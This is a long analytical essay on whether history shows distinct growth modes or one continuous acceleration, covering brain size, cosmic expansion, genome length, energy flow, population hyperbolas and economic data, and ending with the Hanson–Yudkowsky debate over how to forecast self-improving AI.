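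The model also does not produce exponential growth in brain size. b* cannot exceed the square root of R, however useful brains become. With R at 10, the limit is about 3.2 times the *Homo habilis* brain, or just under 2,000 cubic centimetres. Chu also fixes the range of brain sizes in advance, so selection can favour the largest brains in the population but cannot produce larger ones. He suggests letting the range grow with the average as a possible extension. He also notes that the same equations could describe the evolution of body mass, so they give no particular reason to treat brains as the forerunner of an economy.

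Chu compares his results with skulls, not population estimates, but his equation for N* allows a rough comparison with those estimates too. With R at 10, the quantity in square brackets rises only 1.84-fold between *Homo habilis* and *Homo sapiens*. If labour and land have equal weight (α = 0.5), the population grows 3.4-fold, whereas Hanson's hunting population grew 400-fold. Matching Hanson's figure on a fixed area of land would require an α of about 0.9, which would mean that crowding hardly reduced the food each person could find. Otherwise, most of the growth must have come from new territory. Hominids certainly spread, but the model gives no estimate of how much of that spread their brains made possible.

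To justify joining brain size to population, a model would have to let tools, brains and population all affect one another, and produce a population that doubles about every 230,000 years without assuming that rate. It would also have to cover the animals that came before hominids. Chu's simulation covers ten million years, less than 2% of the time spanned by the brain growth mode, and it is not obvious that slightly larger brains would allow a larger population of fish.

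Total brain tissue, the number of animals multiplied by their average brain size, could link the brain-size and population series. Based on Hanson's population figures and Chu's brain sizes, total human brain tissue grew about 900-fold in the hunting era, doubling roughly every 200,000 years. Extending this measure back to the Cambrian would require estimates of how many animals were alive at each date, and Hanson's brain series gives only the size of the largest brains.

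## Starting earlier still, with genomes or the universe

Hanson has twice put the universe at the front of his sequence, before animal brains. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he counted five eras, one each for the universe, brains, the hunting economy, the farming economy and the industrial economy, all of which "doubled in size at fixed intervals". The universe's era runs from shortly after the big bang to the first animals. Each later era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. The next transition would then be the fifth, rather than the third as it is when the sequence starts with human hunters.

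Hanson presents the two oldest eras as speculation. He wrote on his blog that the article's published opening, where a change "more dramatic" than the farming and industrial revolutions is expected, was a bit too bold. In his last draft, he had written that a change "may" follow and would be "just as dramatic".

### The expanding universe as a growth mode

If brains doubled every 34 million years, Hanson's 2008 range of 60 to 250 requires the universe to double every 2 to 8.5 billion years. In his 2004 essay, the one Finney reposted, Hanson wrote that the distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years, so the largest brains grew about 300 times faster. This factor is outside the 2008 range, which suggests that he had switched from distance to volume, since volume doubles in a third of the time.

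Measurements with the Hubble telescope put the current expansion rate at 73.2 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light-years of distance. Distances will double in 9.8 billion years at that rate, according to Lab Manager's *NASA's Hubble Finds Universe Is Expanding Faster Than Expected*. Volume doubles in about 3.3 billion years, which makes the speed-up factor from the universe to brains 96. Volume is the fairer choice because Hanson measures brains by mass. The factor of 300 compares a length with a mass. Comparing the distance between galaxies with the length of a brain would also give 96.

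A factor of 96 fits comfortably among the later ones, but it uses today's expansion rate, and the universe has not grown at that rate for most of its history. While gravity dominated, volume grew roughly as the square of the universe's age:

V ∝ t².

The universe's volume doubles each time its age rises by a factor of √2, so each doubling takes about 41% of the time that has already passed. A doubling took about 410 million years when the universe was one billion years old, and about 2.1 billion years when it was five billion years old. Under exponential growth, these times would have been equal.

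Hanson writes in his essay that the slowest growth mode started first, but the universe grew much faster when it was young. At an age of about 80 million years, its volume was doubling every 34 million years, as fast as Hanson's brain mode. At about 560,000 years, its volume was doubling as fast as the human population in his hunting mode.

Astronomers find that the universe's expansion is now accelerating. Physics Today's *Universe's growth rate slowed in the past* (2012) reports that gravity slowed the expansion between 11 and 7 billion years ago and that dark energy has sped it up since. Acceleration here means that distant galaxies recede at increasing speeds, but the percentage growth rate, which sets the doubling time, is still falling slowly towards a constant. Hanson wrote in 2004 only that the expansion "is becoming exponential", and most of the exponential growth lies in the future,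 long after the first animals supposedly ended the universe's era.

The number of doublings is just as uncertain. The 2004 essay says that the universe has barely completed one doubling time, which is the result of dividing its age of 14 billion years by a doubling time of ten billion. This measures elapsed time rather than growth. By the square rule, volume has grown about 190-fold since the universe was one billion years old, which is 7.6 doublings. Steady doubling every 3.3 billion years would have produced only 15-fold growth over the same period. Starting at one million years instead gives more than 27 doublings, and the phrase "shortly after the big bang" doesn't specify a starting point.

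The universe doesn't fit Hanson's explanation of why modes follow one another either. He argues that each mode begins when the previous one grows large enough to enable it. But gravity holds galaxies and planetary systems together while the space between galaxies expands, so doubling the volume of the universe gave animals on Earth no more room, food or energy. Hanson seems to have since dropped this era. *Our Eight Great Contests*, a post on his blog, counts four eras, starting with animals, and says the largest animal brains doubled in roughly 40 million years.

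### Sharov's genome series

Hanson's 2004 essay skipped life before animals because too little was known to identify its growth rates. In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006), the geneticist Alexei Sharov proposed a growth rate for this period. He measured an organism's complexity by the length of its DNA, counting only DNA that has a function and does not repeat other DNA. Total length would not work because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans do.

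Genomes do not survive that long, so Sharov's five data points used living species to represent each group at the time it first appeared.

| Group | Living species used | Functional DNA, in base pairs | First appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | The smallest known genomes | 0.5 million | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | A parasite with the smallest known genome | 2.9 million | about 2 billion years ago |
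| Worms | *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 75% of its genome | 73 million | 1 billion years ago |
| Fish | Fugu, a third of its genome | 130 million | 500 million years ago |
| Mammals | Mouse, rat and human, 15% of the genome | 480 million | about 125 million years ago |

The straight line that best fits the logarithms is

log₁₀(y) = 8.64 + 0.89x,

where y is the amount of functional DNA and x is time in billions of years, with negative values for the past. A slope of 0.89 means 7.8-fold growth per billion years, or one doubling every 340 million years. When Sharov shifted the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and a factor of two in size, the growth ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold per billion years. The doubling time then lies between about 250 and 450 million years.

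Sharov gives reasons to expect genomes to grow exponentially, but there are no such reasons for the universe era. A gene that improves DNA copying protects every other gene, including new ones, so larger genomes become easier to maintain. New genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more raw material for them. Larger genomes also build more varied cells and tissues, where new genes can be useful.

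He then extended the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. If genomes grew no faster before the first bacteria than after them, he argued, life began before the Earth formed and arrived as bacterial spores. He asked only that biologists discuss this possibility on equal terms with an origin on Earth. Sharov and Gordon (2013) develop this argument in *Life Before Earth* and give a doubling time of 376 million years. That doesn't match their date for the origin of life, because the 28.7 doublings from one base pair to the 440 million on Sharov's line would take 10.8 billion years. Sharov's original doubling time of 340 million years gives the stated date.

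To estimate a growth mode, one needs only the slope of the line during the Earth's history, so one can reject the extraterrestrial origin and still keep the doubling time. Two of the criticisms that the journal published alongside Sharov's paper therefore don't affect the growth rate over the last 3.5 billion years. Both came from Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had adopted. He compared the extrapolation to using his improving marathon times to predict when he would run at the speed of light, and he objected that life must have begun with a genome of some minimum size, which nobody knows.

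The choice of organisms does affect the estimated growth rate. For the two oldest points, Sharov took the smallest genomes alive today, all from organisms that may have lost genes because they live off others. For the later points, he wanted the groups whose genomes had grown most. He left out plants partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly; the cress *Arabidopsis* has about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal. Sharov defends the small starting genomes as a cautious choice, since larger ones would flatten the line and put the origin of life even earlier. But small starting genomes also make growth look faster, so they are an incautious choice for estimating its rate.

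Eugene Koonin, another reviewer, saw no evidence that the largest prokaryote genomes had grown since life's early history. He proposed a burst of growth, a long pause while all life was prokaryotic, and another burst when eukaryotes appeared. If the largest bacterial genome was already 13 million base pairs long 3.5 billion years ago, as it is today, the largest functional genome has since grown only 37-fold, doubling about every 670 million years. Sharov replied that there was no evidence of an early burst either. His data include only one point for prokaryotes, which is not enough to test either view against the other.

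Adami suggested that a series of exponentials with different rates would be more reasonable than a single one. The four intervals between Sharov's points give doubling times of about 590, 215, 570 and 200 million years, so the rate does not look steady. Some of this unevenness probably comes from the figure for fish. Adami argued that counting only the third of the fugu genome occupied by genes misses DNA that regulates them. Raising the fish figure by half, to 200 million base pairs, would change the last two doubling times to about 340 and 300 million years, but the first would still be about 590 million.

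Sharov and Gordon also extend their account of accelerating complexity through brains, language, books and computers, and estimate that human "functional complexity" now doubles about every 20 years. That is close to the 15 years Hanson gives for industry, but they reach it by changing what they count. IEET's *Moore's law and the origin of life* ridicules one of these steps, in which they calculate a doubling time for language from the growth of written Chinese from 2,500 to 47,000 characters over 3,200 years, then compare it with the growth of brains.

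### How an extra era changes the speed-up factor

Neither Hanson nor Sharov includes genomes in the sequence of growth modes. Adding them, using Sharov's figure of 340 million years, splits the single step of 96 from the universe to brains into two steps of about 10 each. With the slower rate implied by Koonin's account, the steps are about 5 and 20. The later steps below come from Hanson's plain sum without its extra term.

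| Eras counted | Successive speed-up factors | Average factor |
|---|---|---|
| Brains, hunting, farming, industry | 148, 267, 57 | 131 |
| Universe, brains, hunting, farming, industry | 96, 148, 267, 57 | 121 |
| Universe, genomes, brains, hunting, farming, industry | 10, 10, 148, 267, 57 | 47 |

The average here is the geometric mean. If the first era has doubling time T₁, the last has doubling time T₂ and there are n steps between them, it equals

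(T₁/T₂)^(1/n).

The doubling times of the middle eras cancel out, so only the number of those eras affects the average. Adding hominid brains as a slower step between animal brains and the hunting population would reduce the average to about 25. Removing an era would raise it. Without the hunting mode, the step from animal brains to farming would be almost 40,000.

Fitting the human eras to a single series of world product limits how many growth modes one can add, though Hanson's plain sum still needed an unnamed extra term. No single series covers cosmic volume, functional DNA and brain size, so the number of eras before humans depends on who makes the list.

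Hanson could exclude genomes because their growth is uncertain and uneven, but then he would also have to exclude the universe, since its growth was plainly not exponential before animals appeared. Genomes also fit his idea of an enabling scale better than the universe does, because animals need many genes to build different kinds of cells. A list that includes the universe but omits genomes is therefore hard to justify, and it is the one that keeps every factor near or above 60.

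### Energy flow as a single measure

A quantity that could be measured in stars, animals and societies would remove the need to switch measures. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the Harvard astrophysicist Chaisson (2012) proposes measuring complexity by the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. The Sun gives off enormous energy but has so much mass that the figure is only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, compared with about 2 watts per kilogram for a resting or lightly active human body.

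His values rise over time along a single curve, which is shallow for physical systems, steeper for living things and steepest for culture. Hunting, farming and industry all fall within the cultural part, but his values for different stages can still be used to roughly calculate doubling times within and between these phases.

| Change | Watts per kilogram | Approximate time taken | Average doubling time |
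|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, from dwarf to spiral galaxy | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 12 billion years | 3.6 billion years |
| Animals, from fish to mammals and birds | 0.3 to 10 | 500 million years | 100 million years |
| Hunter-gatherers to early farmers | 3 to 10 | 290,000 years | 170,000 years |
| Early farmers to early industry | 10 to 50 | 9,800 years | 4,200 years |
| Early industry to today's richest countries | 50 to 200 | 200 years | 100 years |

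The doubling times shorten at each step, by factors of roughly 36, 590, 40 and 42. But growth may not have been steady within each row. Hunter-gatherers may have used about 3 watts per kilogram for the whole period until farming raised the figure. In that case, energy use per kilogram jumped between eras rather than growing exponentially within them.

The measure also doesn't support a brain mode. It is based on energy use per kilogram, so a brain that grows a thousandfold without using more energy per kilogram counts as no growth. Chaisson finds that brains use about 10 watts per kilogram almost regardless of size, from insects to whales. Mammal brains use two to four times as much per kilogram as reptile brains, which is one or two doublings, compared with the 16 in Hanson's brain mode.

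The definition also changes between animals and people. For an animal, Chaisson counts the energy its body uses. For a society, he counts all the fuel people use but divides it by the mass of their bodies, leaving out buildings and roads. Even with the extra fuel, hunter-gatherers come out at 3 watts per kilogram, below a mouse at 4 and a bird at about 10, so the cultural part of the curve starts below where the biological part ends.

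Chaisson's values measure energy use per kilogram, so they leave out population growth, which is most of what Hanson's series measures before 1800. A rise from 10,000 hunters to four million does not change them. Multiplying the values by population restores that growth. If hunters stayed at 3 watts per kilogram, their total energy use doubled every 230,000 years, as their population did. If farming began about 10,000 years ago with four million people, and the world average rose to 10 watts per kilogram by 1800 and to Chaisson's present figure of about 50, total energy use doubled about every 1,000 years under farming and every 40 years under industry. This gives three human modes, with speed-up factors of about 230 and 25, but the hunting rate and most of the farming rate come from the population estimates. Extending the total to animals would require knowing how much animal life existed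 at each date, which Chaisson's values do not provide.

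## Steps or one continuous acceleration

In his extended sequence, Hanson assumes that growth stayed near one rate for a whole era and then jumped to a much higher one. The main alternative, hyperbolic growth, has no eras. The percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so doubling times keep shrinking, and the farming and industrial revolutions are only bumps on one accelerating curve. The two descriptions imply very different things about the distant past, so evidence from before farming might help decide between them.

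### The 1960 formula

The best-known hyperbola comes from three members of an electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, noted that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. They proposed that humans differ because they communicate. A larger human population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its numbers. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and obtained

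N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7%.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly each time the remaining time halves. With 200 years left, the next doubling takes about 100 years, the one after that 50, and the next 25. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years, so the population becomes infinite on a definite date. The fit put that date at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

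The world had about 8.3 billion people shortly before the date arrived, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula gives 205 billion for the start of 2026. But it had worked well for three decades, and for 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, close to the actual 5.3 billion. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed says it stopped working around 1993.

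Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by discussing how to halve the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population growth. Even if the formula fails after 1993, it may still describe the previous two thousand, or two million, years.

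### Why more people could mean faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make when more people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If A is the level of technology, p the population and g the inventiveness of each person, technology grows at the rate

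(dA/dt) / A = g × p.

Kremer also assumes, like Malthus, that population keeps up with technology, so it grows at the rate

(dp/dt) / p = g × p / (1 − α),

where α measures how much output depends on labour rather than land. The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the rule behind a simple hyperbola.

Using estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. If we ignore the small constant in his regression, population equals 191 billion divided by the number of years left before it becomes infinite, which is almost the same curve as in 1960. In Kremer's fuller model, birth rates fall once incomes rise far enough, which also accounts for the failed date.

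His most original evidence, which doesn't depend on estimates of ancient populations, compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. This ordering supports the idea that larger populations innovate faster, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

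Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, extends the argument from people to the whole economy. Suppose an economy uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. If investment adds one unit to each input, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each is twice as productive. Investment then quadruples too, adding four units to each input and raising it from two to six. Output rises from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Growth accelerates because richer societies can invest more in new technology. Economists before the 1980s usually treated technology as growing independently at a fixed rate.

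### What the early population figures favour

Von Foerster and colleagues ran their formula backwards for fun and got about 200,000 people a million years ago. They warned that the formula assumes a population whose members communicate, and that this assumption loses its meaning in the deep past. For two million BC, the formula gives about 103,000 people, ten times the estimate Hanson uses.

That mismatch is only weak evidence against continuous acceleration, because a hyperbola can have other exponents. In the general form, the growth rate equals s × N^B, where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and a simple hyperbola if B is 1, and any B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC. Traced back from four million people in 10,000 BC, a curve with that exponent gives fewer than 400 people in two million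 BC, while a B of 0.85 gives 10,000.

The estimate in the middle of the hunting era is a better test. The table compares Hanson's three figures with three curves.

| Date | Estimate used by Hanson | Steady doubling every 230,000 years | 1960 formula | Accelerating curve with B = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million BC | 10,000 | 10,000 | 103,000 | 10,000 |
| 750,000 BC | 500,000 | 430,000 | 270,000 | 31,000 |
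| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 4 million | 16 million | 4 million |

Steady growth fits Hanson's figures well, but the accelerating curve misses the middle estimate by a factor of 16. Moving that estimate to 500,000 BC, the latest date its source allows, only reduces the error to a factor of ten. Taken at face value, the figures favour a separate hunting mode. But the middle estimate of half a million is a fixed density multiplied by an area, and the 10,000 for two million BC covers only one lineage. If 300,000 hominids of all kinds were alive then, growth accelerated strongly, with the doubling time falling from 1.7 million years before 750,000 BC to 247,000 years afterwards.

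Kremer used Deevey's older population figures, which also show growth accelerating. The doubling time falls to 22,000 years in the last interval before 10,000 BC, so much of the speed-up came before farming. But between one million and 300,000 BC, the population grew about 4.5 times as fast as Kremer's simple rule predicts from its size. He found some sign of extra growth in early history and suggested that it came from settling new land and from biological evolution.

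His regression can't settle the matter either. In the version that gives long intervals more weight, the uncertainty in the constant term is about 0.001% a year. This is negligible beside modern growth but roughly four times the population's growth rate in the earliest interval. A fit to the full series therefore depends almost entirely on recent millennia.

Roodman leaves out the hunting era. He considers figures for a million or more years ago too conjectural, and he doubts that the same process was at work before people had full language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago. Until then, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of its maker. An advocate of continuous acceleration can thus accept at least one real break, at the start of language.

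### Whether Hanson's comparison of fits is fair

Hanson compared his models with the best-fitting hyperbola on the same 54 estimates of world product. The hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with under 2% for both of his models.

A hyperbola has only two or three adjustable parameters (a level, a final date and perhaps an exponent), while each of Hanson's models has eight. The sum has a level and a doubling time for each of four terms. The CES form has the same for three terms, plus two parameters for the sharpness of the transitions. Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so comparing raw errors favours Hanson's models.

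The number of extra parameters in Hanson's sum does not by itself explain why it fits better. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for extra parameters, would give the sum a penalty of about 20 to 24 points for its five or six. If the 54 errors were independent, the better fit would improve its score by about 185 points. But the errors are not independent. Hanson noticed long waves in them, and only 8 to 24 such waves fit between 10,000 BC and today. With a dozen independent errors, the improvement would still be about 41 points against a penalty of 12 to 15, although the criterion is unreliable when eight parameters describe so few independent data points.

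His choice of a smooth hyperbola as the alternative model is a more serious problem, because that model treats the Black Death as an error in the data. If growth depends on population, losing a third of Europe's people would slow later growth and delay the rest of the curve. A fair comparison needs a model in which such shocks affect later growth.

Roodman added random shocks to the accelerating curve, fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC, and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated histories vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, one economy takes off by 3000 BC and others still have not by AD 5000.

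Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before each date and measuring how surprising the next figure was. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while the four latest figures, all since 1990, were low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which supports Hanson on the industrial revolution. The test doesn't cover the step into farming or anything earlier, because the series starts in 10,000 BC.

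### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Ben Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to decide between steps and one continuous acceleration. His 2020 study, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he estimated B from the population data up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes a simple hyperbola. He gives this result little weight because the data are so poor.

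Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees about the numbers but shows how much the result depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 1. It plainly did not, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. But if the population in the year 1 was higher and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise. Kremer's table shows a rise of about 42-fold, so most of the acceleration disappears.

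Christiano thinks that discarding bad data leaves both sides relying on what they found plausible beforehand, and on that basis he prefers continuous acceleration. It needs fewer parameters, and three plain exponentials poorly describe the acceleration in world product since 1500, the period with the best data. He considers the figures for 100,000 to 10,000 years ago too noisy to support either side. He accepts that zero growth before farming, rather than slow growth, would undermine his view.

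Garfinkel replies that foraging, farming and industrial societies look too different for their growth to follow one rule. Human evolution may have driven most growth among foragers, whereas farming societies grew by clearing land, improving crops and animals, and accumulating tools and livestock. He thinks growth within each era was probably irregular, with a rough ceiling on its rate. Christiano answers that having many differences makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. This answer is stronger for industry than for farming. Christiano himself finds a sudden change plausible for farming, because it can overtake foraging as a source of food.

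Roodman replies that rejecting B = 1 rules out only one speed of acceleration, since any value of B above zero still counts as acceleration by definition. Yakovenko's findings in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* support neither side. He finds that population since 10,000 BC grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 2,100 years, and that growth then gradually accelerated, becoming hyperbolic only around 1700.

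The two views are also closer than they appear. In Hanson's plain sum, the doubling times of hunting, farming and industry are each about 12% of the time from when that mode became dominant to 2027. Steps with those proportions follow a hyperbola. As Roodman points out, growth in steps can also end in a singularity. If every mode lasted eight doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the one before, all the modes after industry would fit into less than fifteen months. Hanson avoids this result by asking only whether one more mode will come, and he expects physical limits to stop the series.

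The disagreement is about whether the growth rate was constant within each era. Settling it requires several good measurements within an era, and these don't exist for the hunting population.

### The test that brain size could offer

The record of brain size is longer. On a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity around the present, a quantity doubles once between 550 and 275 million years ago, because the remaining time halves. In a growth mode with a steady doubling time of 34 million years, it doubles eight times in the same period. If the largest brain weighed 0.12 grams 550 million years ago, the largest brain 275 million years ago would have weighed about a quarter of a gram on the hyperbola and about 31 grams in the steady mode.

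The two predictions differ enough that even rough fossil estimates can help decide between them. By 66 million years ago, the simple hyperbola gives three doublings and a brain of about one gram, while the steady doubling rate of Hanson's brain mode gives about 2,000 grams. *Tyrannosaurus* had a brain of perhaps 400 grams, so the hyperbola is too low by a factor of roughly 400 and the brain mode is too high by a factor of roughly five.

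A more flexible accelerating curve fits better than both. A curve that reaches infinity about 100 million years from now, with a B of about 0.17, passes through the 0.12-gram brain, the dinosaur brain, and today's sperm whale brain. Its doubling time shrinks from 76 million years to 12 million. Because the curve has three adjustable numbers and there are only three brains, a fit was nearly guaranteed, so it shows only that the record is consistent with acceleration. Russell's first analysis of relative brain size already assumed acceleration, because the straight lines on his logarithmic graph are curves of the same family as the 1960 formula.

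Even a perfect fossil record of brain growth would not settle the dispute over human history. Kremer's population curve accelerates because people invent things, and nobody has proposed a mechanism linking brain growth to the same curve or the same final date. Brains could have grown exponentially while population grew hyperbolically, or the other way round.

If the capacity that matters is some power of brain size, the shape of the growth curve, unlike the speed-up factor, does not depend on which power it is. An exponential remains an exponential, and a hyperbola still goes to infinity on the same date. We can therefore test whether brains grew at a steady rate without knowing how much a doubling of brain size increases capacity.

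### Lists of milestones

Some writers avoid the change of units by counting events. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected more than a dozen lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation and merged them into 28 milestones. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, plotted fifteen such lists in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. On logarithmic scales, the time from each event to the next falls along a nearly straight line from the origin of life to the computer. In the physicist Alexander Panov's list of about twenty turning points, each interval is roughly 2.7 times shorter than the one before, and the intervals shrink towards zero early in this century.

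The lists look like good evidence for one continuous acceleration. A 150-fold speed-up, typical of Hanson's steps, is spread over about five of Panov's intervals, with no long flat stretch between them. But the same data can lead to different forecasts. Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue, whereas Modis fitted an S-shaped curve and concluded that the pace of change would soon peak.

Critics object that people remember recent events better and list them more densely, which alone could produce the straight line. Suppose important events had occurred at a constant rate for four billion years, and the chance that someone lists an event were inversely proportional to its age. The list would then contain as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 100 million and a billion years ago. The intervals between listed events would shrink steadily towards the present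 even though events had not become more frequent.

Kurzweil used many lists to guard against the bias of any single author. But the compilers all lived at about the same time, so they share a tendency to favour recent events. They also chose what to count as one event. Farming can be a single milestone or a dozen, with separate entries for wheat, goats, ploughs and irrigation, and it is easier to split events this way for periods that left more evidence.

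A list compiled in 1800 would probably have crowded its last entries into the eighteenth century, and its intervals would have converged on a date near 1800. By contrast, the population curve of von Foerster and colleagues would have pointed to roughly the same century whenever it was drawn, because a person alive in 800 counts as much as one alive in 1950. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

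## Whether brain evolution belongs in the same class as farming and industry

Hanson's extended sequence treats the growth of animal brains, the rise of humans, farming and industry as four changes of the same kind, and the next big change as a fifth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, disputed this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments.

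### Hanson's four transitions

In June 2008 Hanson wrote that growth has been steady over long periods, with rare jumps to faster modes that came with little warning. He counted "perhaps four" of these jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He used them as his reference class for the arrival of advanced AI.

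He called this approach an outside view, a term from psychology for predicting a case from the record of similar cases while ignoring its details. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment that shows why this can work. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had usually finished earlier essays.

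Hanson thought that most writing about advanced AI repeats the students' mistake of imagining step by step how events will unfold, which lets small errors in each step add up. A pattern in past growth rates doesn't depend on a step-by-step prediction. He also predicted that people would find reasons to treat the next transition as an exception, as investors had done with internet companies.

According to Hanson, the two men agreed that long-term trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so". They disagreed about how much weight this trend deserves and whether it is a single trend.

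### Trends whose causes change

Yudkowsky mainly objects to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, and if minds running a million times faster took over their work, he sees no reason to expect the next doubling to take the usual 18 months.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this to an argument in economics. For years, while the United States central bank was trying to restrain inflation, higher inflation had gone with lower unemployment. When the bank tried to reduce unemployment by no longer restraining inflation, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the old relation shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that forecasters need to model what people want and can do, because a relation between two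 surface statistics may not hold after a change of policy.

Natural selection made animal brains grow, whereas people make economies grow. An AI that could redesign itself would be a third cause of growth, and Yudkowsky doubted that a curve fitted to growth from the first two causes would extend to growth from the third.

The comparison with Moore's law doesn't quite fit Hanson's argument. Hanson expects the industrial growth trend to break when AI arrives, and he extrapolates the typical size of earlier breaks rather than the industrial doubling time. Growth on his list has already sped up several times while its causes changed, so one more change of cause does not refute his argument.

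But Yudkowsky also asked why the past transitions resembled each other, and whether the same reasons still apply. This question is harder for Hanson to answer. His idea that each mode begins once the previous one has grown large enough may explain when a transition happens, but it does not explain why growth then becomes about a hundred times faster, rather than three or ten thousand times.

### The facts without the label

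In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky suggested listing the evidence as bare facts. To predict when a student will finish their homework, a forecaster might have well over a hundred records of students' planned and actual finishing times, and the next case is about as similar to those records as they are to each other. For AI, Hanson has only four doubling times, one each for animal brains, hunters, farmers and the industrial economy. Yudkowsky thought that without a label grouping these cases together, farming implies very little about an AI that improves itself.

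Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in 2008 about Hanson's use of a single word for both his past transitions and AI. He thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, because the word already implies that the cases are alike in the way that matters.

Removing labels can make even a good theory look arbitrary. A falling apple and the orbiting Moon seem unrelated until someone compares their accelerations. Cases belong in the same class if they share a quantity that behaves in the same way. Farming and industry share world product, but that measure doesn't apply to animal brains, so the objection is much stronger against including brains than against including the later cases.

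### Other possible classes

Others have put advanced AI in quite different classes, as the table shows. Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis".

| Proposed class | Past cases | What it suggests about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to faster growth (Hanson) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Another large jump in the growth rate |
| Changes in how designs improve (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break too large for past trends to predict |
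| Progress in computing (Kurzweil) | Decades of Moore's law | Computing power keeps doubling on schedule |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming (a contributor to the blog Less Wrong) | Failed prophecies | Nothing much happens |

Yudkowsky offered his own class mainly to show how easy it is to make one. It has two members, half as many as Hanson's. He said he would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions. He pointed out that whatever happens, people will be able to find cases it resembles afterwards.

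Yudkowsky leaves animal brains out of his class because most of what an animal such as a cat learns is lost when it dies, whereas natural selection accumulates improvements over generations. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. Brains therefore had little lasting effect on the world until humans began to pass on designs through language and writing. On this view, the growth of brains before humans was a product of natural selection, like the growth of bodies, and did not change how natural selection worked. Yudkowsky also thought farming set too low a standard for Hanson's list.

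### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered that every analysis, including Yudkowsky's, ignores some details and keeps others. For example, we consider a hammer's volume and mass when judging how easy it is to carry in a tool kit, but its texture and colour when judging how it would look on a wall. Comparing the hammer to a mask is superficial when packing the tool kit but sensible when decorating the wall. Whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose of the analysis, so the dispute should be about which features help to predict growth.

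Yudkowsky replied that even choosing volume and mass as the relevant features depends on causal reasoning about how someone packs a tool kit. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass but won't fit in the kit, and we think to consider shape only because we understand what packing involves.

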